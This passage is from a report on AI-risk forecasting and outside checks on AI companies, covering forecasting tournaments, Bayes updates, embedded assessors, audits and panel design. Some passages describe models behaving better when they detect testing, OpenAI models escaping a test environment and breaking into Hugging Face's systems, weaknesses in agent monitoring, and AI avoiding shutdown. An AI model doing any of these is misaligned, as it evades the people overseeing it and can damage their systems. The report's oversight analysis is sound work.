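Participants blamed the format too. In comments on the institute's announcement, one said that replies often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the subject. They also said their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another said they had never changed their mind in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn. Karger agreed that the tournament should have asked fewer questions and given the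 debates more structure.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of being proved wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This gives their explanation some support, but someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous suddenly in 20 years would make the same forecasts.

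### Does a good short-term record help?

A board cannot yet settle the matter by checking which side has forecast better. When 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

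This undermines two popular arguments, one on each side. The first is that the tournament's best forecasters think AI is safe, so everyone else should relax. The second is that the people who saw AI progress coming were the ones who feared it.

Forecasting skill could still be useful for long-term questions despite this result. Noise in the short-term scores may have hidden a real correlation. Suppose luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in those scores. A true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as only 0.1, below the roughly 0.15 needed for statistical significance with 169 people. The organisers also found few large differences between the short-term forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI and those of the third least worried. If both groups predict much the same thing for 2024, the events of 2024 can't show which group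 is right about 2100.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so the result may show more clearly which group forecasts better. For now, a good forecasting record is a reason to trust someone's habits of reasoning, but it gives a board no basis for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

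### The case for trusting the superforecasters

People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Suppose a thousand people read the arguments, and a hundred of them conclude that the risk is 20% while the other 900 conclude that it is 0.1%. Half of the worried group then join the field, along with 1% of the unworried. The field would have 50 worried members and nine unworried ones, and a survey would find a median estimate of 20%, although the median among all the readers was 0.1%.

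The tournament shows signs of such selection. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also found that the AI experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. That could be because worried people read more about safety, or because reading about safety gives people good reasons to worry.

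Selection can explain why the experts agree, but it can't show that they are wrong. In the example, specialists would report 20% whether the true risk was high or negligible. A board should therefore give little weight to how many specialists share a view and judge their arguments separately. The superforecasters were self-selected too. Three declined Karger's invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and didn't expect to enjoy the questions, so those who took part may have been more worried about AI than superforecasters in general. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to join, so the true gap could be wider than the tournament found.

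The superforecasters' other advantage is their respect for base rates. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, and the world usually changes slowly. But however dangerous the world is, anyone who checks the historical record will find no human extinctions, because an extinction would have left nobody to check. Worried experts instead point out that less intelligent species, including large mammals on most continents, often died out when a more intelligent species such as humans arrived. Both are outside views, and most of the disagreement is about which one to use.

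The groups also differ in how far they trust long chains of reasoning. Hadshar cites an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities, each assuming that the previous steps had happened:

- People become able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically: 65%
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%
- Making such systems safe is much harder than making ones that merely look attractive to use: 40%
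- Some of them seek power in ways that cause enormous damage: 65%

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 14%. A sceptic who halves each one gets 0.8%, one-sixteenth of his answer, without calling any step impossible. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but not to expect the true one to be lower. Someone who thinks each step is slightly more likely will get well above 14%, and a chain of this kind leaves out every other route to disaster.

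### The case for trusting the experts

The superforecasters were less accurate than the specialists about AI progress, as their forecasts of test scores showed. They also had little time to learn about AI, because the tournament covered many other subjects. A generalist who spent a few evenings on AI was comparing first impressions with opinions specialists had formed over years.

The best reply is that the disagreement remains after both corrections. In a later project, described in the next part, a group of mostly superforecasters spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk alone and barely changed their estimates. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, while AI experts put it at 6% on the same assumption. So even if the superforecasters were badly wrong about the pace of AI, that would explain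 only part of the difference.

The assumption was AGI by 2070, though, and people who learned it was coming in 2030 might give a much higher figure. Starting from base rates probably also made the superforecasters worse at predicting AI progress. That is a reason to move some way towards the experts' estimates, but nobody can say how far.

Karger warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be wrong in the same direction. He suggested checking whether a decision changes when one group's figure replaces the other's. It does change in Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the dangers. Clancy treats the tournament as the best available source on biological catastrophes, and his results depend heavily on which group's estimates he uses. Other decisions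 are easier because the groups agree. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the various risks. A board has to decide separately what level of risk should trigger action, before it sees the estimates.

### Near-term questions that would change minds

Since nobody can score the long-term forecasts, researchers have looked for events in the next few years that would bring the two sides closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an eight-week project in spring 2023. It recruited 22 people who already disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were all subject experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

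| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 31 | 80 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

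An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' failure to move is also limited evidence, because the institute had chosen them for their low estimates. Superforecasters with more typical views might have moved further.

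The last two rows show that much of the disagreement is about timing. The sceptics thought AI could well go badly, but probably centuries from now. However, the "very bad outcomes" included not only extinction but also the death of half of humanity or a collapse in well-being.

Participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about progress on many AI capabilities and about near-term economic effects, which dominate public debate, were weaker cruxes.

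### How far should one result move each side?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if catastrophe is coming / chance of the result if it isn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For example, the result could be METR's possible finding. According to Karger, the sceptics gave that finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about ten. The concerned participant's likelihoods below are invented.

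| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance of the finding if catastrophe is coming | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the finding if it isn't | 30% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 10 |
| Risk after the finding | 33% | 1% |
| Risk if 2030 passes without it | 12.5% | 0.09% |

The concerned participant's 20% risk estimate equals odds of 0.25. The finding would double those odds to 0.5, a probability of 33%. If 2030 passes without the finding, the odds are multiplied by 40%/70%, and the risk falls to 12.5%.

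The sceptic treats the finding as much stronger evidence than the concerned participant does, yet the gap between them grows from 20 points to 32. The sceptic would then need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 25 to reach even 20%. If nothing happens by 2030, the gap shrinks to about 12 points, but only because the concerned participant lowers their estimate. The sceptic already expected this outcome, so their estimate hardly changes.

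A board can ask each adviser to fill in the second and third rows before the result arrives. Otherwise an adviser who dislikes the result can say they expected it all along.

This method fails when the two sides have different cruxes, as these groups mostly did. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so an answer that changes one group's view may not change the other's. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, but this is of little use if everybody is waiting for everybody else. Answers that arrive in 2030 are also too late for a decision due next month.

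### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. It can show whether people disagree about how soon AI will arrive or about what it will do. The first row below gives the tournament forecasts of participants who later answered a follow-up survey, and the other two rows give their conditional answers in that survey, as Hadshar reports them:

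| Chance that humanity goes extinct | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, because of AI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The groups are nine times apart in the first row and just over twice as far apart as agreement in the last, which fits the later finding that much of the dispute is about timing. (Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered, and the second and third questions didn't say that AI had to be the cause.)

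A board can also use conditional forecasts to check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. The total risk can't be lower than the risk with AGI multiplied by the chance of AGI. Someone who gave the superforecasters' first two answers would have to put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 0.225 / 1, or 22.5%. But the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, which implies a chance of at least 50% by then. The definitions differed, and a group's medians don't have to be consistent in the way one person's answers do, but the mismatch is large enough that a board should ask each forecaster for all three numbers and to explain any contradiction.

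It is dangerous to read a conditional forecast as an estimate of a decision's effect. Suppose forecasters say that a catastrophe is more likely if a company delays its next model than if it releases the model on time. They may expect the company to delay only when it has found something alarming. A board that took the forecast as advice would release the model when it had good reason to delay. The board can reduce this problem by asking forecasters to assume that a coin toss decides whether to delay. But nobody can observe both outcomes, so the comparison can never be scored.

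### Paying people to predict each other

For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the closest predictions scored best. The idea is that the best way to predict a careful group's answer is to think carefully about the question yourself.

Karger described an experiment that supports this for short-term questions. The researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. The first received no reward for accuracy, the second earned money for being close to the real outcome, and the third earned money for being close to superforecasters' forecasts. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first.

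In the tournament, the people who predicted others best gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters were better overall at predicting others only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts.

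Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. That lowers their scores and may be a sign of poor judgement in general, but someone can misjudge their colleagues' opinions and still be right about AI.

Reciprocal scoring works worst when one person knows something the rest of the group doesn't. If an AI company researcher has seen an unpublished test result that convinces her the risk is 30%, but she expects the panel to say 2%, she will earn the most by answering 2%. A board that uses this method should ask for her own estimate separately, and not pay her for agreeing with anyone.

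## Checking a company's safety claims from outside

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

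The public statement may well have been true, but nobody who read only that could have known how close the judgement was. Every company chooses which evidence to publish, so a regulator who relies on safety claims will often be in the same position. The regulator needs an outsider who can see the evidence and is free to report what it shows.

### Why access and independence conflict

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models from a distance. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a nearly finished model isn't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to a warning, which a test of the model won't reveal. The model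 may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, stands to gain work from the deeper access it recommends, but its reasons are good.

An assessor who works inside a company has to accept confidentiality duties, and she needs the company's goodwill to be allowed back. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the company's secrets, but it also means most of the assessor's colleagues can't check her reasoning.

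The public learns of a problem only if somebody both finds it and reports it:

chance of disclosure = chance of finding the problem × chance of reporting it

Access raises the first number and can lower the second. If p is the chance that a problem exists and d is the chance of disclosure if it does, then after a clean report the remaining chance of a problem is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In this invented example, p is 40% and nobody raises false alarms.

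| Who checks | Finds it | Reports it | Chance of disclosure | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without access | 20% | 100% | 20% | 35% |
| Company staff | 90% | 20% | 18% | 35% |
| Embedded assessor | 70% | 80% | 56% | 23% |
| Embedded assessor who fears losing access | 70% | 30% | 21% | 34% |

An embedded assessor is much more useful than the others as long as she reports freely. If she doesn't, her report of no problems is about as informative as one from somebody who had no access to the company.

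### METR's six people at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use internal tools much as the company's own risk-assessment staff do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. They study a broad subject, the risks of building Anthropic's models. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

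Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR largely meets this standard. It is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. But its research uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, and a company that became hostile could withdraw that access.

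On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion, but other experts can't see that evidence.

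Parliament can't see the unredacted report either. After a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't provide it. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. Readers who once had to trust Anthropic on this question now have to trust METR, which has much less to gain from a flattering answer. This is progress, but it makes readers depend heavily on one small organisation.

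### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give outsiders employee-level access. The first agreements, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Each of the four assessors has an agreed subject, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| Assessor | Who chooses the questions | What they can see | Limits on publishing | Money |
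|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within a broad remit on risk | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Anthropic can require redactions | Donations; free use of models |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, within one large training run | Versions of the model, training and test records, monitoring records | OpenAI can redact and ask for delay | As above |
| Apollo Research | Agreed with OpenAI: four claims about whether models subvert human control | Selected models, training data, test results and staff | As above, and OpenAI must confirm what its staff say | Has its own monitoring product |
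| Transluce | Agreed with OpenAI: how good its alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | As above, and nothing about unreleased models | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Goodfire | Agreed with OpenAI: problems that arise in training | The inner workings of models | Publishes some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Has its own analysis platform |

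Most of the details about METR, Apollo and Goodfire come from announcements quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo and Goodfire have products that AI companies might want, so good relations with OpenAI could be valuable to them whatever it pays for these assessments. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence.

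In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is unusually frank about the pilot's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends and any further access they request. Transluce says this access is not "employee-like". It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

Transluce will see at least one model that only OpenAI staff use, but can't publish results about it, so the public will learn nothing from Transluce about the models whose risks are hardest to see from outside. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and its directors should read those rather than the public report.

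Apollo's team of six will have four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule stops assessors from publishing unverified gossip. But it also lets the company block publication of much of what staff know but never write down, and access to that knowledge was one of the main reasons for sending assessors inside. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

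In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this and that it chose credible partners.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own safety policy. Publishing that finding wouldn't help attackers, and holding it back may only keep it from the public until after a model is released.

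### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that chooses its own tests and pays for them with public money. It can draw on officials who know about weapons and espionage, which a charity can't easily do. But it needs a company's agreement to see an unreleased model. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), written under its earlier name, the institute described itself as a second check and not a regulator, and said it would not declare any system safe. So a company that cites the institute's tests as proof of safety claims more than the institute does.

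A publicly funded assessor doesn't need to please a customer, but its government may have other reasons to be lenient. In February 2025, the British government gave the AI Security Institute its present name and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute also helps fund METR, so if both give a board the same reassuring view, their opinions are not fully independent.

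American banking offers some evidence about leniency among public examiners. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining certain banks on a timetable set by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared their ratings of the same banks and found that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the study found no sign that they were protecting their own careers. A national AI institute could be lenient for a similar reason if its government hopes that AI companies will bring investment.

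### What outsiders have found

The clearest published example of an outsider correcting a company's safety argument is a review by METR (2026) of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR found four main faults:

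- The sample was too small and the answers too coarse to show much about the overall risk.
- People find it hard to judge how much AI helps them, as METR's earlier research had shown.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. The most useful finding is that the company's published reasons weren't good enough, which a reader could easily leave out by summarising METR's position as "METR agrees that the risk is very low".

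METR published its original review alongside an updated one and told readers to use the original. That matters because a company can correct its report during the review. In METR's first such review, in 2025, both METR and Anthropic revised their documents several times. These exchanges improve the final report, but outsiders can't tell how many mistakes the reviewer caught unless somebody publishes the early version.

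Other checks have found practical flaws. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI's own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), says the British institute sent it more than a dozen reports of flaws in its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute's American counterpart found two new security flaws in one of OpenAI's products. OpenAI's skilled security staff had missed them, which fits the earlier argument that a search for flaws benefits from many people with different methods.

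Investigating an incident is harder. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

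None of these published checks overturned a company's main safety conclusion. The conclusions may have been right, but the companies also chose who could check them, and a company with something to hide is less likely to invite anybody. So we can't tell from the published cases how often an outside check would find a serious problem at a company that didn't want to be checked.

### Audits required by law

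Illinois will take away part of that choice from 2028, when its law SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Charnock and colleagues quote the law's wording, and two details in it could make the audits much weaker than they sound.

The audit covers whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements. One of these is to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had met such requirements even if its framework was poor.

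The developer must also "retain" the auditor, which in ordinary legal usage means that the company hires its own auditor. There is unusually good evidence about how this arrangement can go wrong.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested it in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories with high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. One group went on choosing and paying its auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed the system:

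1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

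The regulator learned almost nothing from these audits. Of every 100 factories, 93 passed. Even if all 7 that failed really were over the legal limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed. A passing report therefore lowered the chance that a factory was over the limit only from 59% to 56%.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over a limit. This figure covers several pollutants. If it also held for particles, a passing report would have lowered the chance that a factory was over the particle limit to about 20%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference didn't come only from hiring better people. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, mainly those that had polluted most.

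The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeat measurements. Both would matter in AI, and the repeat measurements would be harder to copy. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's emissions again, but Anthropic's redactions show how difficult it may be to recheck an AI assessment. The auditors in Gujarat also worked in a market where false reports were routine, whereas AI assessors may care much more about their reputations.

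Evidence from other professions supports the same conclusion, though none of it is as strong as a randomised trial. Until 1974 the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for bond ratings, while its rival Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it also began charging issuers, when the gap closed.

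*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit, and when the same person had audited the factory before. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment so that evaluators can follow changes as they happen, but the second finding suggests that embedded assessors may come to report fewer problems. A company could keep a permanent assessment team and replace some of its members each year, though the team would lose some of its knowledge of the company's systems.

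AI assessment has no settled funding system, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. According to the same announcement, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. The nonprofit assessors rely on donors or work for free, which may not be possible on a much larger scale. Illinois, or another state with a similar law, could copy the Gujarat design by charging developers a levy, assigning the auditors itself and having a second team recheck part of their work.

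### Reports from people nobody invited

Any user of an AI product can find a flaw, and a company can't avoid unwelcome findings by choosing friendly users. Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that companies make it too hard for users to report flaws. Software firms have long published rules for reporting security flaws, and they often pay for good reports. AI companies' programmes, where they exist, tend to cover a narrower range of problems. A researcher who deliberately provokes dangerous output may also be breaking the terms of service, and she risks losing her account or facing legal action.

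Longpre and colleagues propose three changes:

- Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules, so that companies could reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is.
- Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and promise legal protection to people who follow the rules.
- A central system would pass reports to everyone affected, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

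Public reporting doesn't uncover problems that appear only inside a company, where whistleblowers and embedded assessors are the main sources. Companies would also have to sort through many mistaken or trivial reports, and a full public description of a serious flaw can help attackers before anyone has fixed it. Longpre and colleagues' standard form and rules would reduce both of these problems. The protection itself places very little burden on a company, so a refusal to offer it is a bad sign.

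### Signs that an outside check is nominal

A board should worry when it sees several of the features below together. Most honest arrangements have one or two, and METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic has at least one.

- **The company can replace a critical assessor.** Ask who decides whether the contract continues, and whether the assessor hopes to sell the company anything else.
- **The company wrote the questions.** An assessor who may examine only the tests the company already runs is unlikely to discover that it runs the wrong ones.
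- **The report doesn't mention refused requests.** Every assessor should list what they asked to see and didn't get.
- **Nobody else can see the main evidence.** If the public can't, then a regulator, a board committee or a second assessor should.
- **The report appears after the decision it concerns.**
- **The team is too small or lacks the right skills.** Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may not amount to much if evaluators have too few resources. A three-week visit by one person can find flaws but can't show that there are none.
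- **The assessor can't say what they would have missed.** One good test is to hide a few known problems in the material and count how many the assessor finds.
- **The company agrees with every finding and changes nothing.** Ask which recommendations from the last report it has carried out, and who checked.

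## Choosing, questioning and pooling outside judges

An outside assessor can check what a company has already done, but a board deciding on a release also needs forecasts of what will happen afterwards. The board can get these forecasts from its own panel of about a dozen people. Most of the work is writing good questions and choosing the right people.

### Writing the questions

A board should start from its decision and list the events that would change it. Good Judgment takes many of its topics from decision makers, and its *Not So Fast* warns that forecasting otherwise risks becoming a parlour game. A single probability is rarely enough because, as De Neufville points out, decision makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. A board worried about a model's safeguards might therefore ask whether anyone will publish a way round them within three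 months, and whether the company would fix such a flaw within a week.

Every question needs a date, a source and a resolution rule. People have bet real money on questions that are much vaguer than this. According to The Information, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, put the chance of OpenAI announcing the following year that it had developed AGI at 11% to 15%. But AGI has no agreed definition, and OpenAI controls its own announcements. It could announce AGI early to impress investors, or keep quiet about it for legal reasons. If the board wants to know how capable OpenAI's models will be, it could repair the question like this:

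| Part | Original question | Repaired question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI announces that it has developed AGI | An OpenAI model has a time horizon of at least 40 hours at an 80% success rate |
| Date | The following year | METR publishes the figure by 31 December 2027 |
| Source | Not stated here | METR's website |
| Resolution rule | Depends on what counts as AGI | METR's central estimate on that date counts, whatever it publishes later |
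| If the source disappears | Not stated here | Three named researchers decide by majority vote, using published evidence |

The last row avoids cancelling the question if METR stops publishing the figure. Cancelling would be simpler, but METR might stop because the models had become too capable for its tasks to measure, in which case the answer would probably be yes.

The rule should also cover repeated attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey about when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. One respondent noted that with enough evaluations, some AI system would eventually pass by chance. Before sending out a question, the board can ask two people who disagree about AI to resolve it for a few imaginary outcomes. If their answers differ, the question needs rewriting.

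### Choosing the panel

Accuracy on earlier questions about the same subject is the best guide to choosing judges. A superforecaster's record on elections is some evidence that she will forecast AI regulation well, but weaker evidence that she will forecast benchmark scores well. Candidates without a record can take a short test. The board should pick a group of high scorers rather than only the top one, whose score will be partly due to luck.

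A reasonable panel has four generalists with good track records, four independent AI researchers and four company staff. The generalists are likely to know how often similar events have happened, the researchers know what the published measurements leave out, and the staff have seen unpublished results. The researchers should come from different groups, because those who rely on the same measurements will make similar mistakes. The staff should include people who ran the safety tests as well as executives who quote the results.

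Nobody should forecast an event that they can bring about or prevent. The manager who decides the release date can tell the board her plan, and the panel can forecast whether the company will keep to it.

Confidentiality is harder to handle. If an employee gives a 98% chance that a model will be released by Friday, anyone who sees the number learns the company's plans. Staff should give their forecasts only to the board or to an organiser who has agreed to keep them secret, and they need the company's permission to use what they know. If a regulator does not get that permission, it should record that the staff forecasts rest only on public information.

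### Forecasting before discussion

Everyone should receive the same briefing at the same time. It should contain the exact questions, the history of each measure, the latest figure with its date, and the main arguments on each side. Old figures misled some respondents to the AI Digest survey, so the organiser should send corrections to everyone.

The briefing shouldn't contain anybody else's forecast. ForecastBench includes market prices with some of its questions, and both its AI systems and its superforecasters saw them. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), quotes one superforecaster who wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". That may well have been sensible, but if twelve people start from the same price, the board gets something much closer to one opinion than to twelve. The board can look up the price itself and compare it with the panel's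 forecasts afterwards.

Panellists then write down their forecasts and reasons without seeing anyone else's. Once all the forecasts are in, the organiser circulates them without names and asks the people with the highest and lowest numbers to explain themselves. A call is probably better than a comment thread, since participants in the 2022 tournament complained of waiting a week for replies. Everyone then revises in private. (The procedure resembles the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s.)

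Discussion is worthwhile because teams consistently outperformed individuals in the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials, according to Good Judgment. But people can also converge out of politeness. To guard against this, the organiser can ask everyone who changes their forecast to name the fact or argument that persuaded them, and keep the forecasts from before and after the discussion to see which were more accurate.

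The board should look at each group's forecasts separately before combining them. Suppose eight outsiders give a 20% to 30% chance that a model will pass some test by June, and four staff say 95% because they have watched an unreleased model pass it. The median of all twelve forecasts will lie between 20% and 30%, so it won't reflect what the staff saw, which is the most useful information available. In this case the board should ask the staff what they have seen and then follow their forecast.

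### Pooling the answers

When no group has decisive private information, the board can pool the forecasts. Taking the median is the safest method for a new panel because one careless answer barely changes the result. It also works for dates and quantities.

The average of log-odds makes more use of confident forecasts. For a probability p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

If three people give probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, their log-odds are 0.405, 0.847 and 1.386, which average 0.880. That average converts back to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.880)), or 71%.

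Extremising means pushing a pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than 1. Multiplying 0.880 by 1.5 gives 1.320, or 79%. It may seem odd that the pooled forecast is now close to the most confident person's, but this can be right when people know different things. If all three started from 50% and found completely separate evidence, Bayes' rule says to multiply their odds:

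1.5 × 2.33 × 4 = 14

Odds of 14 to 1 equal a probability of 93%. If the judges all relied on the same evidence, there would be no reason to go beyond 71%. Most panels fall between these cases, and a multiplier of 1.5 is one guess at how far to adjust the pooled estimate.

| Forecasts | Median | Simple average | Average of log-odds | Log-odds × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70%, 80% | 70% | 70% | 71% | 79% |
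| 60%, 70%, 80%, 0.1% | 65% | 53% | 26% | 17% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

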